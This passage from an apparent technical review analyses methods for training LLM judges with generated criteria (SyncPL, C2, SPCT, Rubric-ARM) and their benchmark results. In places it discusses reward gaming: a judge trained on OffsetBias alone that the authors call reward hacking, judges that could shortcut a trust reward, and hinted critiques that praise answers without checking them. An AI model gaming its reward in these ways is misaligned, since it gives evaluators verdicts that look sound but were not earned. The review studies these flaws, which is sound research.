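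Keeping the sign of the margin would fix the ranking. The three criteria in the example would score +3, +0.75 and −3, so the misleading one would come last. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) uses a margin signed by the label. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) rewards criteria by how often the preferred answer outscores the rejected one, regardless of the margin's size. Comparing every score of the plain answer with every score of the technical one in the table would give the three criteria 100%, 62.5% and 0%.

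Some evidence suggests that checking the direction matters in practice. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) extracted criteria from 1,000 preference pairs and first ranked them partly by how many of the extracted differences each one covered. Some of the top criteria separated answers well but did not reliably predict which answer people preferred. Length, for instance, can distinguish the answers in many pairs even if people prefer the longer one only half the time. *PReMISE* then dropped criteria under which the preferred answer did not score higher often enough. Judges' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over four datasets, three judges and two prompt formats. The original ranking used frequency instead of margin, so this is indirect evidence about SyncPL. The smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, still did better with no criteria.

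### Are confident, unanimous judgments more reliable?

SyncPL's rules would do little harm if large margins and unanimous verdicts were nearly always right. But the judgments under a criterion are likely to share mistakes, because they come from the same model and each pair of them uses the same scoring guide. If four judgments were instead independent, each with a 75% chance of being right, a unanimous right verdict would be 81 times as likely as a unanimous wrong one.

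Language models do repeat their errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that a model repeats in all 15 further samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. The problem is worse for a judge choosing between two answers, because only one verdict can be wrong and any two wrong judgments must therefore agree.

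A judge's confidence may not help much either. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on pairs of search results. One judge, Gemma, had an average confidence of 0.979 when it chose correctly and 0.964 when it did not. This confidence measure differs from SyncPL's score margin, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a judge's more emphatic verdicts are better to learn from. Many of the errors in that test were flips, in which a judge changed its preference when the two results swapped places. Repeating a judgment with the answers in the same order cannot reveal these errors. The Fennec project checked for them by swapping the answers and discarding examples on which the verdict changed.

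### The long reasoning format

Liang and colleagues also trained a version called SyncPL-o1, after OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. They joined judgments under different criteria into one long evaluation that alternates between chosen and rejected judgments. A cue to keep going follows each correct judgment, and a cue to reflect follows each one that contradicts the label. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these evaluations, again with DPO.

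The trained model works through several criteria in a single run, so a developer does not have to call it separately for each one. The label determines which cue follows each judgment. The model has no label when it judges new answers, so it has to detect its own mistakes.

### Results

The 8-billion-parameter starting model was trained by distillation, using evaluations written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback and from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter judges' biases. The baselines include a scalar Llama-3-8B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and CLoud, a hybrid that writes a critique and then outputs a number.

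| Model | RewardBench average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Auto-J | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Llama-3-8B | 72.4 | 94.7 | 44.9 | 66.2 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 78.1 |
| CLoud | 76.0 | 94.3 | 46.5 | 78.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained as a judge | 65.7 | 80.7 | 49.8 | 64.0 | 68.1 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained as a judge | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | – | – |
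| Distilled Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 92.9 | 61.8 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 73.2 |
| SyncPL, rejection sampling | 82.1 | 94.1 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| SyncPL, DPO | 83.1 | 93.3 | 71.3 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| SyncPL-o1 | 84.2 | 93.9 | 73.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 77.8 | 73.5 |

Most of the improvement on RewardBench came from distilling the larger teacher. Distillation raised Llama-3.1-8B's average by 13.6 points, from 65.7% to 79.3%, and the best version of SyncPL added another 4.9 points. DPO scored one point higher than rejection sampling overall. It scored 4.9 points higher on hard chat and 1.6 higher on safety, but 0.8 lower on ordinary chat and 1.8 lower on reasoning.

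SyncPL-o1 and Llama-3.1-70B are really tied, although Liang and colleagues emphasise that SyncPL-o1 outperformed the larger model, 84.2% to 84.0%. Averaging the four category scores gives a lead of 0.1 points, and the table lists spreads of up to 1.12 beside SyncPL-o1's category scores. Matching a model almost nine times as large is still a good result for an 8-billion-parameter judge, although the larger model had no training as a judge.

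The scalar Llama-3-8B model beats every version of SyncPL on the other two tests, Auto-J and MT-Bench, which measure agreement with preferences over chatbot conversations. It scores 79.3% on Auto-J and 78.1% on MT-Bench, compared with 78.0% and 74.8% for SyncPL's best version, which uses rejection sampling alone. DPO and the long format lowered accuracy on both tests, so ranking criteria did not produce the gains here that it did on RewardBench.

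### How much the training data contributed

SyncPL's largest advantage over the scalar baseline is on hard chat, where its DPO version leads by 26.4 points. The baseline did not train on OffsetBias, which Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, built for this kind of test. Each of its 8,504 pairs contrasts a good answer with one that has a serious error but an attractive style. Liang and colleagues retrained SyncPL on each dataset separately:

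| Training data | Rejection sampling, RewardBench average | DPO, RewardBench average | DPO, chat | DPO, hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both datasets | 82.1 | 83.1 | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| UltraFeedback only | 77.9 | 78.8 | 94.9 | 54.4 |
| OffsetBias only | 80.7 | 79.8 | 85.5 | 71.2 |

The version trained only on UltraFeedback allows a fairer comparison with the scalar baseline. Its lead on RewardBench is 6.4 points, down from 10.7 with both datasets. The comparison is still uneven because SyncPL also learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher and started from a newer Llama model.

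DPO on OffsetBias alone lowered the average and reduced accuracy on ordinary chat to 85.5%. Liang and colleagues call this reward hacking. Park and colleagues, who created OffsetBias, had warned developers not to use it alone because it consists of counterexamples to common biases and so introduces a bias in the opposite direction.

Scalar models benefit from OffsetBias too. Park and colleagues used it to raise an 8-billion-parameter scalar model's RewardBench score from 85.8% to 89.8%, with hard chat rising from 65.1% to 80.7%. Weighting the four categories equally, as in SyncPL's table, puts the final score at 89.4%, about five points above SyncPL-o1. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 93.7% for a scalar model with 8 billion parameters and 85.2% for one with 0.6 billion. SyncPL was therefore not a leading reward model on RewardBench when it appeared, but because these models trained on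 different data, the scores do not show that scalar training is the better method.

### One criterion instead of several

SyncPL was also meant to make judging take less computation. A judge that uses ten criteria has to generate 21 texts (the list of criteria, ten scoring guides and ten judgments), while a judge that uses one criterion generates three.

On RewardBench, the distilled model and the rejection-sampling version both improved as they used more criteria, by up to 18.2% and 12.6% respectively on reasoning. The DPO version was already accurate with one. The clearest numbers come from a separate experiment in which Liang and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B judge on the Fennec data and tested it on Auto-J, leaving out ties:

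| Judge | Agreement with one criterion | Agreement with five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Fennec | 68.63 | 74.14 |
| SyncPL, rejection sampling | 70.92 | 75.17 |
| SyncPL, DPO | 78.60 | 79.69 |

After DPO, the model performs better with one criterion than it does with five after rejection sampling alone, and adding four more criteria after DPO gains only about a point. This is the best evidence for the method, but the test resembles the training data, since the Fennec data includes about 3,000 dialogues from Auto-J's training set.

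The improvement may come from better scoring guides and judgments, which DPO also trained the model to write, rather than from the ranking of criteria. A better judge would do well with almost any sensible criterion. Training on the reordered lists alone would show how much the ranking contributes, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

Liang and colleagues also used the judges' comments to improve weak answers. In MT-Bench conversations, they rewrote answers by Llama-2-7B Chat that had scored below 3. GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers rose from 6.26 to 6.85 out of 10 with the rejection-sampling judge, and to 7.08 with the DPO judge. The comparison doesn't include rewriting without comments, so some of the gain may come from rewriting alone. The difference between the two judges is better evidence that DPO made the comments more useful.

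### Training without a larger teacher

Liang and colleagues tested whether the method needs a stronger model by having Llama-3.1-8B generate all its own training data. The resulting judge was up to 25.9 points worse than the distilled model, with especially large gaps on chat and safety. SyncPL's training still improved it in most categories, but not on safety. The researchers conclude that a small model needs high-quality evaluations to learn from. This fits their first trial, in which the same model got worse after training on its own evaluations.

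DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion at a time, was also trained with the long format. It averaged 67.3% on RewardBench, slightly above Llama-3-8B's 65.0%. There is no score for DeepSeek-V2-Lite before training, so it is hard to tell how much SyncPL helped.

### Where SyncPL goes wrong

Liang and colleagues attributed 60% of the errors on chat questions to a preference for shorter answers, 27% to highly ambiguous cases, and 13% to misread intentions and the model's limits.

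In a typical length error, the user asked who created Superman. One answer named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster and gave the year. The other also mentioned the comic in which the character first appeared, and was labeled the better answer. The judge was applying a criterion about accuracy and found both answers accurate, so it went outside the criterion and chose the shorter one because the user had not asked for the extra details.

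Liang and colleagues argue that the shorter answers are not necessarily worse, and that the labels may reflect a taste for long answers at the time. That is a reasonable defence for Superman, but the training data may have strengthened the judge's preference for short answers. GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers in OffsetBias and tends to write long ones, so a judge could learn from the dataset that long answers are usually wrong. Chat accuracy dropped when SyncPL was trained on OffsetBias alone, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

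One of the supposedly ambiguous cases looks more like an ordinary mistake. The user wanted keywords for TikTok advertisements, no more than five at a time, but had not named a product. The preferred answer asked what the product was, while the other offered ten general themes. The judge noticed the limit of five and chose the ten themes anyway. Park and colleagues call a similar failing "empty reference bias", in which a judge prefers an answer that makes up missing information to one that asks for it.

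### The limited pool of criteria

SyncPL can only choose among the ten criteria the model generates, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the "critical" criterion is only the best of those ten. Reordering the criteria doesn't help if none of them captures the difference between two answers. The instructions for writing the criteria give relevance and correctness as examples, which may encourage generic criteria that both answers meet.

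They suggest using a stronger model to write the criteria, or storing a large collection of criteria and retrieving the relevant ones for each prompt. A stored collection might also help with the problem they started from. Because the same criterion would come up in many preference pairs, a developer could estimate its weight from the labels, as in compositional preference models, instead of relying on the size of the margin.

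## Labelling criteria by their effect on the judge

A judge might reach the same verdict without a criterion, so a large score margin under that criterion does not prove that it helped. C2 ("Cooperative yet Critical reward modeling", Kawabata and Sugawara, April 2026) compares the judge's verdict with and without a criteria set. It labels a set helpful if the set leads the judge to the answer that the preference label favours or makes a correct judge more confident, and misleading if the set does the reverse. C2 then uses both kinds to train a criteria generator and a judge that decides whether to follow the criteria it receives.

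### How much criteria change a verdict

Kawabata and Sugawara began with two experiments on the hard part of RM-Bench. Each prompt has three good answers and three worse ones, with one of each written concisely, one in detailed plain text and one in detail with formatting. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the better answer in the hard comparisons has the simpler style. Most reward models did no better than guessing on these pairs when *RM-Bench* (2024) introduced them.

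The judges were Tulu3-8B-SFT, a Llama model with fairly light training, and Qwen3-8B. The researchers used GRPO to train each one to reason in writing and reach the labelled verdict on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The labels come from a language model's ratings, not from people. For each judge, the same model before GRPO training wrote the criteria, which are a short analysis followed by a few yes/no questions.

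In the first experiment, each judge saw one criteria set per pair. The researchers measured the change in the probability that it gave to the labelled verdict:

Δ = p(label | prompt, answers, criteria) − p(label | prompt, answers)

Most changes were close to zero. Among the larger ones, harmful changes clearly outnumbered helpful ones for Tulu3, while the two were more evenly split for Qwen3.

The judges might not have been using the criteria, or the criteria might have been too poor to help. To find out which, the researchers sampled five sets of criteria per pair and had GPT-5 rate each set from 1 to 5. They kept 300 pairs that had at least one good set (rated 4 or 5) and one poor set (rated 1 or 2).

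| Criteria given to the judge | Tulu3-8B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random set | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Good set | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Poor set | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The criteria clearly affected the judges' decisions. But the experiment is partly circular, because GPT-5 read both answers and rated the criteria partly by whether they separated the better answer from the worse one. Its instructions reserved a score of 1 for criteria that would lead to incorrect judgments and a 5 for those that would reliably lead to correct judgments. If GPT-5 can tell which answer is better, the sets it rates highly should improve accuracy almost by definition.

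One of the paper's examples shows how the ratings favour criteria that give away the solution. The prompt describes a plate on top of an apple, says that someone carries the plate from the kitchen to the dining room, and asks where the apple is. A set rated 1 tested whether the answer accurately explains the apple's final location, while a set rated 4 tested whether it mentions that the apple did not move with the plate.

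### A margin signed by the label

To produce training data, Kawabata and Sugawara use the original model as both generator and judge. Let c be the prompt with its two answers, l the labelled verdict, l̄ the opposite verdict and r a criteria set. The judge's margins without and with the criteria are

m₀ = log p(l | c) − log p(l̄ | c)

m(r) = log p(l | c, r) − log p(l̄ | c, r)

Unlike SyncPL's absolute margin, this one has a sign, which is positive when the judge favours the labelled answer. The selection rules are:

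- r is helpful if m(r) > max(0, m₀)
- r is misleading if m(r) < min(0, m₀)

Suppose that without criteria the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the wrong one 0.60. Then the margin is m₀ = log(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41. A helpful set of criteria has to raise the margin above 0, and a misleading set has to lower it below −0.41.

| Criteria set | Probability of the right answer | Margin | Result |
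|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | +0.85 | Helpful |
| Q | 0.45 | −0.20 | Discarded |
| R | 0.20 | −1.39 | Misleading |

Set Q moves the judge in the right direction but leaves it with the wrong verdict, so it counts as neither helpful nor misleading. If the judge had started at 0.60, Q would be misleading, because it would turn a right verdict into a wrong one. "Helpful" therefore describes what a set does to one judge on one pair, so the same text could get a different label with another judge.

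Because of the comparison with m₀, criteria that change nothing do not pass, as they can in the OpenRubrics filter.

The model writes 16 sets of criteria for each pair. The researchers keep the helpful set with the highest margin and the misleading set with the lowest, and sample up to five more times if either kind is missing. They found both kinds for 4,903 of the 5,000 training pairs with Tulu3 and 4,648 with Qwen3. So for more than 90% of pairs, each model could write some criteria that led it to the right verdict and others that led it to the wrong one. This is compatible with the tiny effects in the first experiment, which used one random set per pair instead of the most extreme of 16 or more.

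Some of those extremes are probably due to luck. The judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so the probability of the verdict depends on the reasoning produced in that run. Kawabata and Sugawara do not describe averaging the margin over several runs. Without averaging, choosing the highest of 16 margins favours sets of criteria that happened to be judged with good reasoning.

### Training the generator and the judge

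The generator is trained with DPO, using the helpful set of criteria as the chosen text and the misleading set as the rejected text. Its input is the prompt and both answers, without the label. Unlike SyncPL's two orderings of one list, these two sets can contain entirely different criteria, so the generator can learn to change which criteria it writes.

The judge learns by GRPO on two kinds of task. In one, it compares the answers without criteria. In the other, it also receives a helpful or misleading set and must say which kind it is before giving its verdict. Each training pair with both sets appears three times, once without criteria and once with each set. The reward for a task with criteria is

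R = 0.6 · (verdict) + 0.3 · (trust decision) + 0.1 · (format)

where each term is +1 if correct and −1 if not. A right verdict with a wrong trust decision earns 0.4, while a wrong verdict with a right trust decision earns −0.2.

For each new pair, C2's generator writes one criteria set, and the judge gives a verdict and labels the set helpful or misleading. If the label is helpful, C2 returns the verdict. If it is misleading, C2 discards the verdict and runs the judge again without criteria. This takes about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as judging without criteria, or 4.8 seconds per pair instead of 2.0 with Qwen3-8B.

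In the training data, helpful sets of criteria lead towards the labelled answer and misleading ones lead away from it, so a judge can take a shortcut to the trust reward by deciding which answer it prefers and then approving any criteria that agree. A judge that did just this would follow criteria only when they didn't change its verdict. The paper has no figure for how often the trust decisions are correct, but its examples include both sound and careless ones.

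In one sound rejection, the task was to write a function that splits text at commas and spaces, but one criterion required the function to preserve words containing commas. The judge recognised that commas separate words in this task, rejected the criteria and chose the right answer. In a careless rejection, a user in Scotland had asked whether gas or electric heating would be cheaper. The judge rejected the criteria for not requiring a comparison of efficiency, although the first criterion required one.

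### Accuracy

Kawabata and Sugawara compared C2 with the judges from their first experiments, which were trained on the same 5,000 preference pairs but without criteria. They also gave those judges criteria written by the same 8-billion-parameter model or by the larger Qwen3-32B. JudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average |
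|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tulu3-8B-SFT** | | | | | |
| Untrained as a judge | 67.2 | 56.1 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 45.3 |
| Trained, no criteria | 73.7 | 64.9 | 45.6 | 35.8 | 55.0 |
| Trained, self-written criteria | 70.8 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 35.2 | 52.8 |
| Trained, Qwen3-32B's criteria | 84.9 | 77.7 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| C2 | 77.2 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 39.8 | 58.3 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | | |
| Untrained as a judge | 89.1 | 80.1 | 69.7 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
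| Trained, no criteria | 89.8 | 81.3 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| Trained, self-written criteria | 90.8 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| Trained, Qwen3-32B's criteria | 91.3 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 78.5 |

Self-written criteria lowered Tulu3's average from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised Qwen3's by only 0.9 points. C2 beat the trained judges without criteria by 3.3 points with Tulu3 and 3.8 with Qwen3, and policies trained on its verdicts also did better. With Qwen3-8B, C2 matches criteria from a model four times as large, which the researchers emphasise, but with Tulu3 it is 12.1 points behind.

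Qwen3's largest gain was on RM-Bench, where its accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.8%. But the untrained Qwen3-8B that Xie and colleagues tested scored almost as high without criteria, so the comparison within C2's experiments is more informative than the final score.

Extra computation does not explain the improvement on RewardBench. The researchers gave the ordinary trained judge 2.5 times as many votes as C2, so that both used about the same number of tokens. C2 stayed two to three points ahead with Tulu3 and about two with Qwen3, whether C2 had 4 votes or 32.

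### Which parts of C2 matter

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives averages over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The last two rows show these averages for the ordinary judges in the previous table.

| Version | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full C2 | 64.5 | 83.5 |
| C2's judge, untrained generator | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary judge, C2's generator | 62.7 | 81.2 |
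| Both trained without misleading sets | 60.9 | 80.7 |
| Ordinary judge, self-written criteria | 58.6 | 80.5 |
| Ordinary judge, no criteria | 61.4 | 79.6 |

Training the generator makes its criteria more useful to an ordinary judge. Accuracy with Tulu3 rises from 58.6%, which is worse than using no criteria, to 62.7%, which is slightly better. With Qwen3, accuracy rises by only 0.7 points.

Removing the misleading sets lowered performance the most, and Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that both models need to learn what to avoid. That version also replaces DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the helpful sets, so part of the drop may come from the change of method.

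The ablations leave out C2's judge working without any criteria. Its training included thousands of additional comparisons, some with criteria that argued for the wrong answer, and this practice may have made it a better judge in general. A further experiment suggests that it did. The researchers returned to the 300 pairs with good and poor criteria sets and varied the mixture:

| Judge | Tulu3-8B, 90% good sets | Tulu3-8B, 90% poor sets | Qwen3-8B, 90% good sets | Qwen3-8B, 90% poor sets |
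|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained judge | 53 | 39 | 73 | 52 |
| C2 | 51 | 46 | 76 | 70 |

C2 is much less sensitive to poor criteria, as intended. But its judge is probably also better than the ordinary one without any criteria. With Qwen3, C2 scored 70% when nine in ten sets of criteria were poor, while the ordinary judge scored 61.0% on the same pairs without criteria. The few good sets can't account for much of that difference. With Tulu3, the weaker model, C2 scored 46% on the poor mixture, less than the ordinary judge's 50.3% without criteria.

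### Criteria that point at an answer

C2's generator is always given both answers and instructed to find the most effective way to distinguish their quality. One effective way is to decide which answer is better and write criteria that favour it. The selection rule rewards this, because a set that clearly favours the labelled answer is likely to produce a large margin. A "helpful" set may therefore tell the judge which answer is better instead of giving it a standard for deciding.

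Some of the paper's examples come close to this. In one, a user asks how to make bubble solution. Answer A is a single sentence that recommends vinegar and leaves out soap, while answer B has two recipes, ideas for wands and some tips. According to the analysis in the criteria set, B "excels in Completeness and Helpfulness" and A is incomplete. The judge receives this analysis along with the questions. The first question is whether the answer has multiple detailed recipes, optional variations and practical tips, which describes B so closely that a good answer with one correct recipe would fail.

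A mathematics problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and least common multiple is 112. One answer gives 72, which is correct, and the other gives 120. C2's generator produces a question about whether the answer identifies 72 or gives an incorrect sum such as 120. The untrained model had already written almost the same question, so C2's training did not cause the question to reveal the correct answer here.

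Criteria can also separate two answers without stating the result. In another problem, an equation has three distinct positive integer roots that add up to 7. The wrong answer used 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. Before training, Tulu3 wrote that the other answer was more accurate, then added vague questions about completeness and helpfulness. After training, it wrote a criterion that named neither answer and checked whether the roots satisfied the condition on their sum. A generator could have written that criterion from the prompt alone, and it would work on any other answer.

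The results with Qwen3-32B suggest that criteria do pass their writer's verdict to the judge. Qwen3-32B used the same instructions, so it also saw both answers. Its criteria raised Tulu3's accuracy on JudgeBench from 35.8% to 59.2%, almost the score of an untrained Qwen3-8B judging alone. Telling a weak judge the solution would help this much on such difficult questions, but telling it to check the reasoning probably wouldn't.

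None of this invalidates C2's benchmark scores, because the generator does not see the label for a test pair and can leak only its own verdict. But if it often leaks that verdict, C2 is closer to a pair of judges than to one judge applying a standard. A developer might then get the same gain by training the generator to write an ordinary critique. The criteria would also be less useful to a person checking the judgment, since they would justify a choice the generator had already made.

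The comparison with equal computation does not settle this, because it gave the ordinary judge more votes from the same model rather than adding a separately trained one. The researchers' inspection of the criteria doesn't settle it either, because they had no category for criteria that reveal the verdict. They examined 80 sets from the untrained Qwen3-8B and 80 from C2's generator without knowing which model had written each. The share without errors rose from 35.0% to 52.5%, and the share that relied only on vague questions fell from 33.8% to 5.0%. This is good evidence that training makes criteria clearer. However, the share with requirements that went beyond the prompt rose from 12.5% to 18.8%, which the researchers attribute to the pressure to distinguish the answers.

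### Testing for a leaked verdict

Researchers who study written explanations met the same problem earlier. They often score an explanation by how much more accurately a model predicts the label when it reads the explanation. *REV* (2022) describes a score of this kind, called rationale quality, that does not account for explanations that simply state the label. C2's Δ has the same form but uses probabilities instead of right and wrong predictions.

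In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction for explanations of a model's output. An explanation leaks if a second model can predict the output from it alone, without the original question. They calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two gains with equal weight. If 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other 20 raise it by 2, the ordinary average is 8.4 points and the adjusted one is 6. Hase and colleagues do not treat leaking as a fault in itself, since they estimated that human explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

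For C2, the equivalent test would be to give a judge the criteria without the prompt or answers and ask which answer wins. This would catch a statement that B excels but miss the question about 72 and 120, because the judge could not tell from the criteria which answer contains which number. A developer could catch that kind of leak by applying the criteria to new answers to the same prompt, or by comparing C2 with a generator that sees only the prompt. Kawabata and Sugawara report neither.

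Another useful experiment would measure how readily the judge accepts an opinion in its input. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which a judge sees a randomly chosen score presented as a genuine earlier evaluation. If its scores differ consistently from those it gives without seeing the earlier score, it is not judging independently. The same could be done with C2 by adding to the analysis a sentence that praises a randomly chosen answer.

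Hiding the answers from the generator prevents it from leaking a verdict on them, but using the judge's verdict as the training signal still has problems. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a generator that sees only the prompt, then rewarded it when its criteria led a judge to score the preferred answer higher. Average preference accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the criteria agreed less with those written by experts. The generator replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy. A requirement that both answers meet does not help the judge separate them, so this reward does little to encourage the generator to include it. C2's margin has the same limitation.

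A generator can also learn from contrasts between answers without seeing the ones being judged. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) has it compare alternative answers to the prompt. In every subject area, criteria written with these alternatives gave higher accuracy than criteria written without them on RM-Bench pairs whose worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted. Seeing two answers therefore still gives some of the benefit when they are not the two that the judge has to compare.

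## Training the criteria generator and the judge by reinforcement learning

SyncPL and C2 both assess which criteria are useful before training on them. Reinforcement learning can skip that step. A model writes criteria, applies them and reaches a verdict, and the whole output is rewarded if the verdict matches the human label. Over many examples, criteria that lead to correct verdicts should become more common. Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT) applies this idea to a single model that both writes the criteria and judges, while Rubric-ARM alternates between training a separate generator and a separate judge.

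### The pilot behind SPCT

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University first tested whether criteria, which they call "principles", help a judge. They ran GPT-4o four times on each pair of answers to write criteria and score the answers, and kept the criteria whose scores agreed with the label. They then compared judges using no criteria, self-generated criteria and the filtered criteria on RewardBench's hard chat questions and on instruction-following pairs from PPE, another preference benchmark.

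| Judge | Criteria | Hard chat (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o's own criteria made almost no difference, while the filtered ones added 1.5 to 1.7 points. Gemma gained much more on hard chat, but the filtered criteria came from a stronger model. The filter also appears to have used the labels of the test pairs, which a reward model does not have when it judges new answers. GPT-4o's gain is small given that advantage. Still, the gain gave the researchers a reason to train a model to write better criteria.

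### Rejection sampling with and without a hint

In SPCT, one model reads the prompt and all the answers, writes criteria, critiques the answers against them, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. Because the criteria and the critique are in a single output, one reward can train both.

Training started with rejection sampling. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three evaluations for each prompt. The researchers discarded evaluations that did not give the best answer the highest score. They also discarded prompts on which all three evaluations were right, because these were too easy to teach the smaller model much.

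On some prompts, the model rarely or never identified the best answer. The researchers therefore also sampled evaluations with a hint that named the best answer, and kept those whose scores agreed with it. This produced training examples for hard prompts, but the hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. When the hint gives away which solution is correct, the model can praise that solution without checking its steps. The resulting evaluation passes the filter and trains the next model to state conclusions confidently without working them out.

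### The reward

The second stage uses GRPO, and the model no longer gets a hint. Its reward is

- +1 if the best answer gets a strictly higher score than every other answer
- −1 otherwise

Scores of 8 and 6 in the right order earn the same reward as 10 and 1, and a tie counts as a failure. The model also learns to rate single answers to questions with a known solution, where it earns +1 only if its score matches the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

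Using −1 for failure instead of 0 makes no difference, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

Liu and colleagues relied on a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the reward has no term for the quality of the criteria or the format of the output. They tried four strengths, from 0 to 0.08, and found the strongest the most stable. When the penalty was too weak, the model tended to collapse on some kinds of data, such as ordinary chat and harmlessness, and became biased towards others.

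### What each part of SPCT contributed

The researchers trained Gemma-2-27B this way and removed parts of the method one at a time. The scores are averages over RewardBench, RMB and two parts of PPE.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SPCT | 69.9 |
| Without written criteria | 67.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without rejection sampling first | 68.7 |
| Rejection sampling only | 68.8 |
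| Rejection sampling only, without hinted samples | 68.0 |
| Rejection sampling only, without unhinted samples | 67.4 |
| Neither rejection sampling nor reinforcement learning | 66.1 |

Writing criteria added 2.4 points. Part of that gain could come from the extra text, since judges often do better when they write more before deciding. Testing a version that writes equally long notes without criteria would separate the two effects.

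Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%, almost as much as rejection sampling alone. Combining them added only about one more point. A scalar model trained on comparable data scored 68.6%. SPCT's accuracy rose to 72.8% with sampling 32 evaluations and voting among the ones that a second reward model rated highest.

Removing the unhinted samples hurt performance more than removing the hinted ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts made the hinted samples less useful. There may also have been more unhinted samples, because the researchers sampled each prompt three times without a hint and once with one. Other results fit the shortcut explanation better. On RewardBench, reinforcement learning raised the reasoning score most, from 79.2% to 83.8%, and changed the other categories by about a point or less. The shortcuts had also been most common in reasoning,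 and the model's evaluations lengthened most there during reinforcement learning.

The trained model's criteria also helped GPT-4o as a judge. With them, GPT-4o scored 78.1% on hard chat and 58.3% on instruction following, slightly better than with the filtered criteria from the pilot, even though the trained model had not seen the labels when it wrote them. The trained model itself scored 78.3% and 59.8%. The criteria may have helped GPT-4o because they were good, or because they revealed which answer the trained model preferred after reading both, as C2's criteria sometimes do.

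### Rubric-ARM: criteria as a hidden variable

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of Qwen3-8B. One generates criteria from the prompt alone, and the other judges two answers using the prompt and those criteria.

Rubric-ARM treats the standards behind a person's choice as a hidden variable, an unobserved quantity that helps explain the data. Both models share one objective:

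maximise E[1(o = o\*)], with r ~ generator(x) and o ~ judge(x, a, b, r)

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the answers, r is the criteria set, o is the judge's verdict and o\* is the label. The indicator 1(o = o\*) equals 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, so the objective is the expected preference accuracy.

Xu and colleagues compare their procedure to expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden values and fitting a model that depends on them. The resemblance is loose, because expectation-maximization would estimate the criteria behind a choice from all the data, including the answers and the label, while Rubric-ARM's generator receives only the prompt. The generator can therefore learn what people usually want from such a prompt, but not why a particular person chose a particular answer.

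### Training in turns

Both models first learn by imitation from the kind of data that trained Rubric-RM, the reward model from the OpenRubrics project. Reinforcement learning then runs for three rounds, each on a different part of the data and each with two phases:

1. **The judge learns while the generator stays fixed.** The generator writes one criteria set per pair, which the researchers store and reuse. The judge writes seven judgments under those criteria and earns a reward for the right verdict. A second reward encourages it to explain its assessment of every criterion before deciding. The order of the two answers is random.
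2. **The generator learns while the judge stays fixed.** The generator writes six criteria sets per prompt. The judge gives one verdict under each, always choosing its most likely next word so that chance plays no part, and a set earns 1 if the verdict is right.

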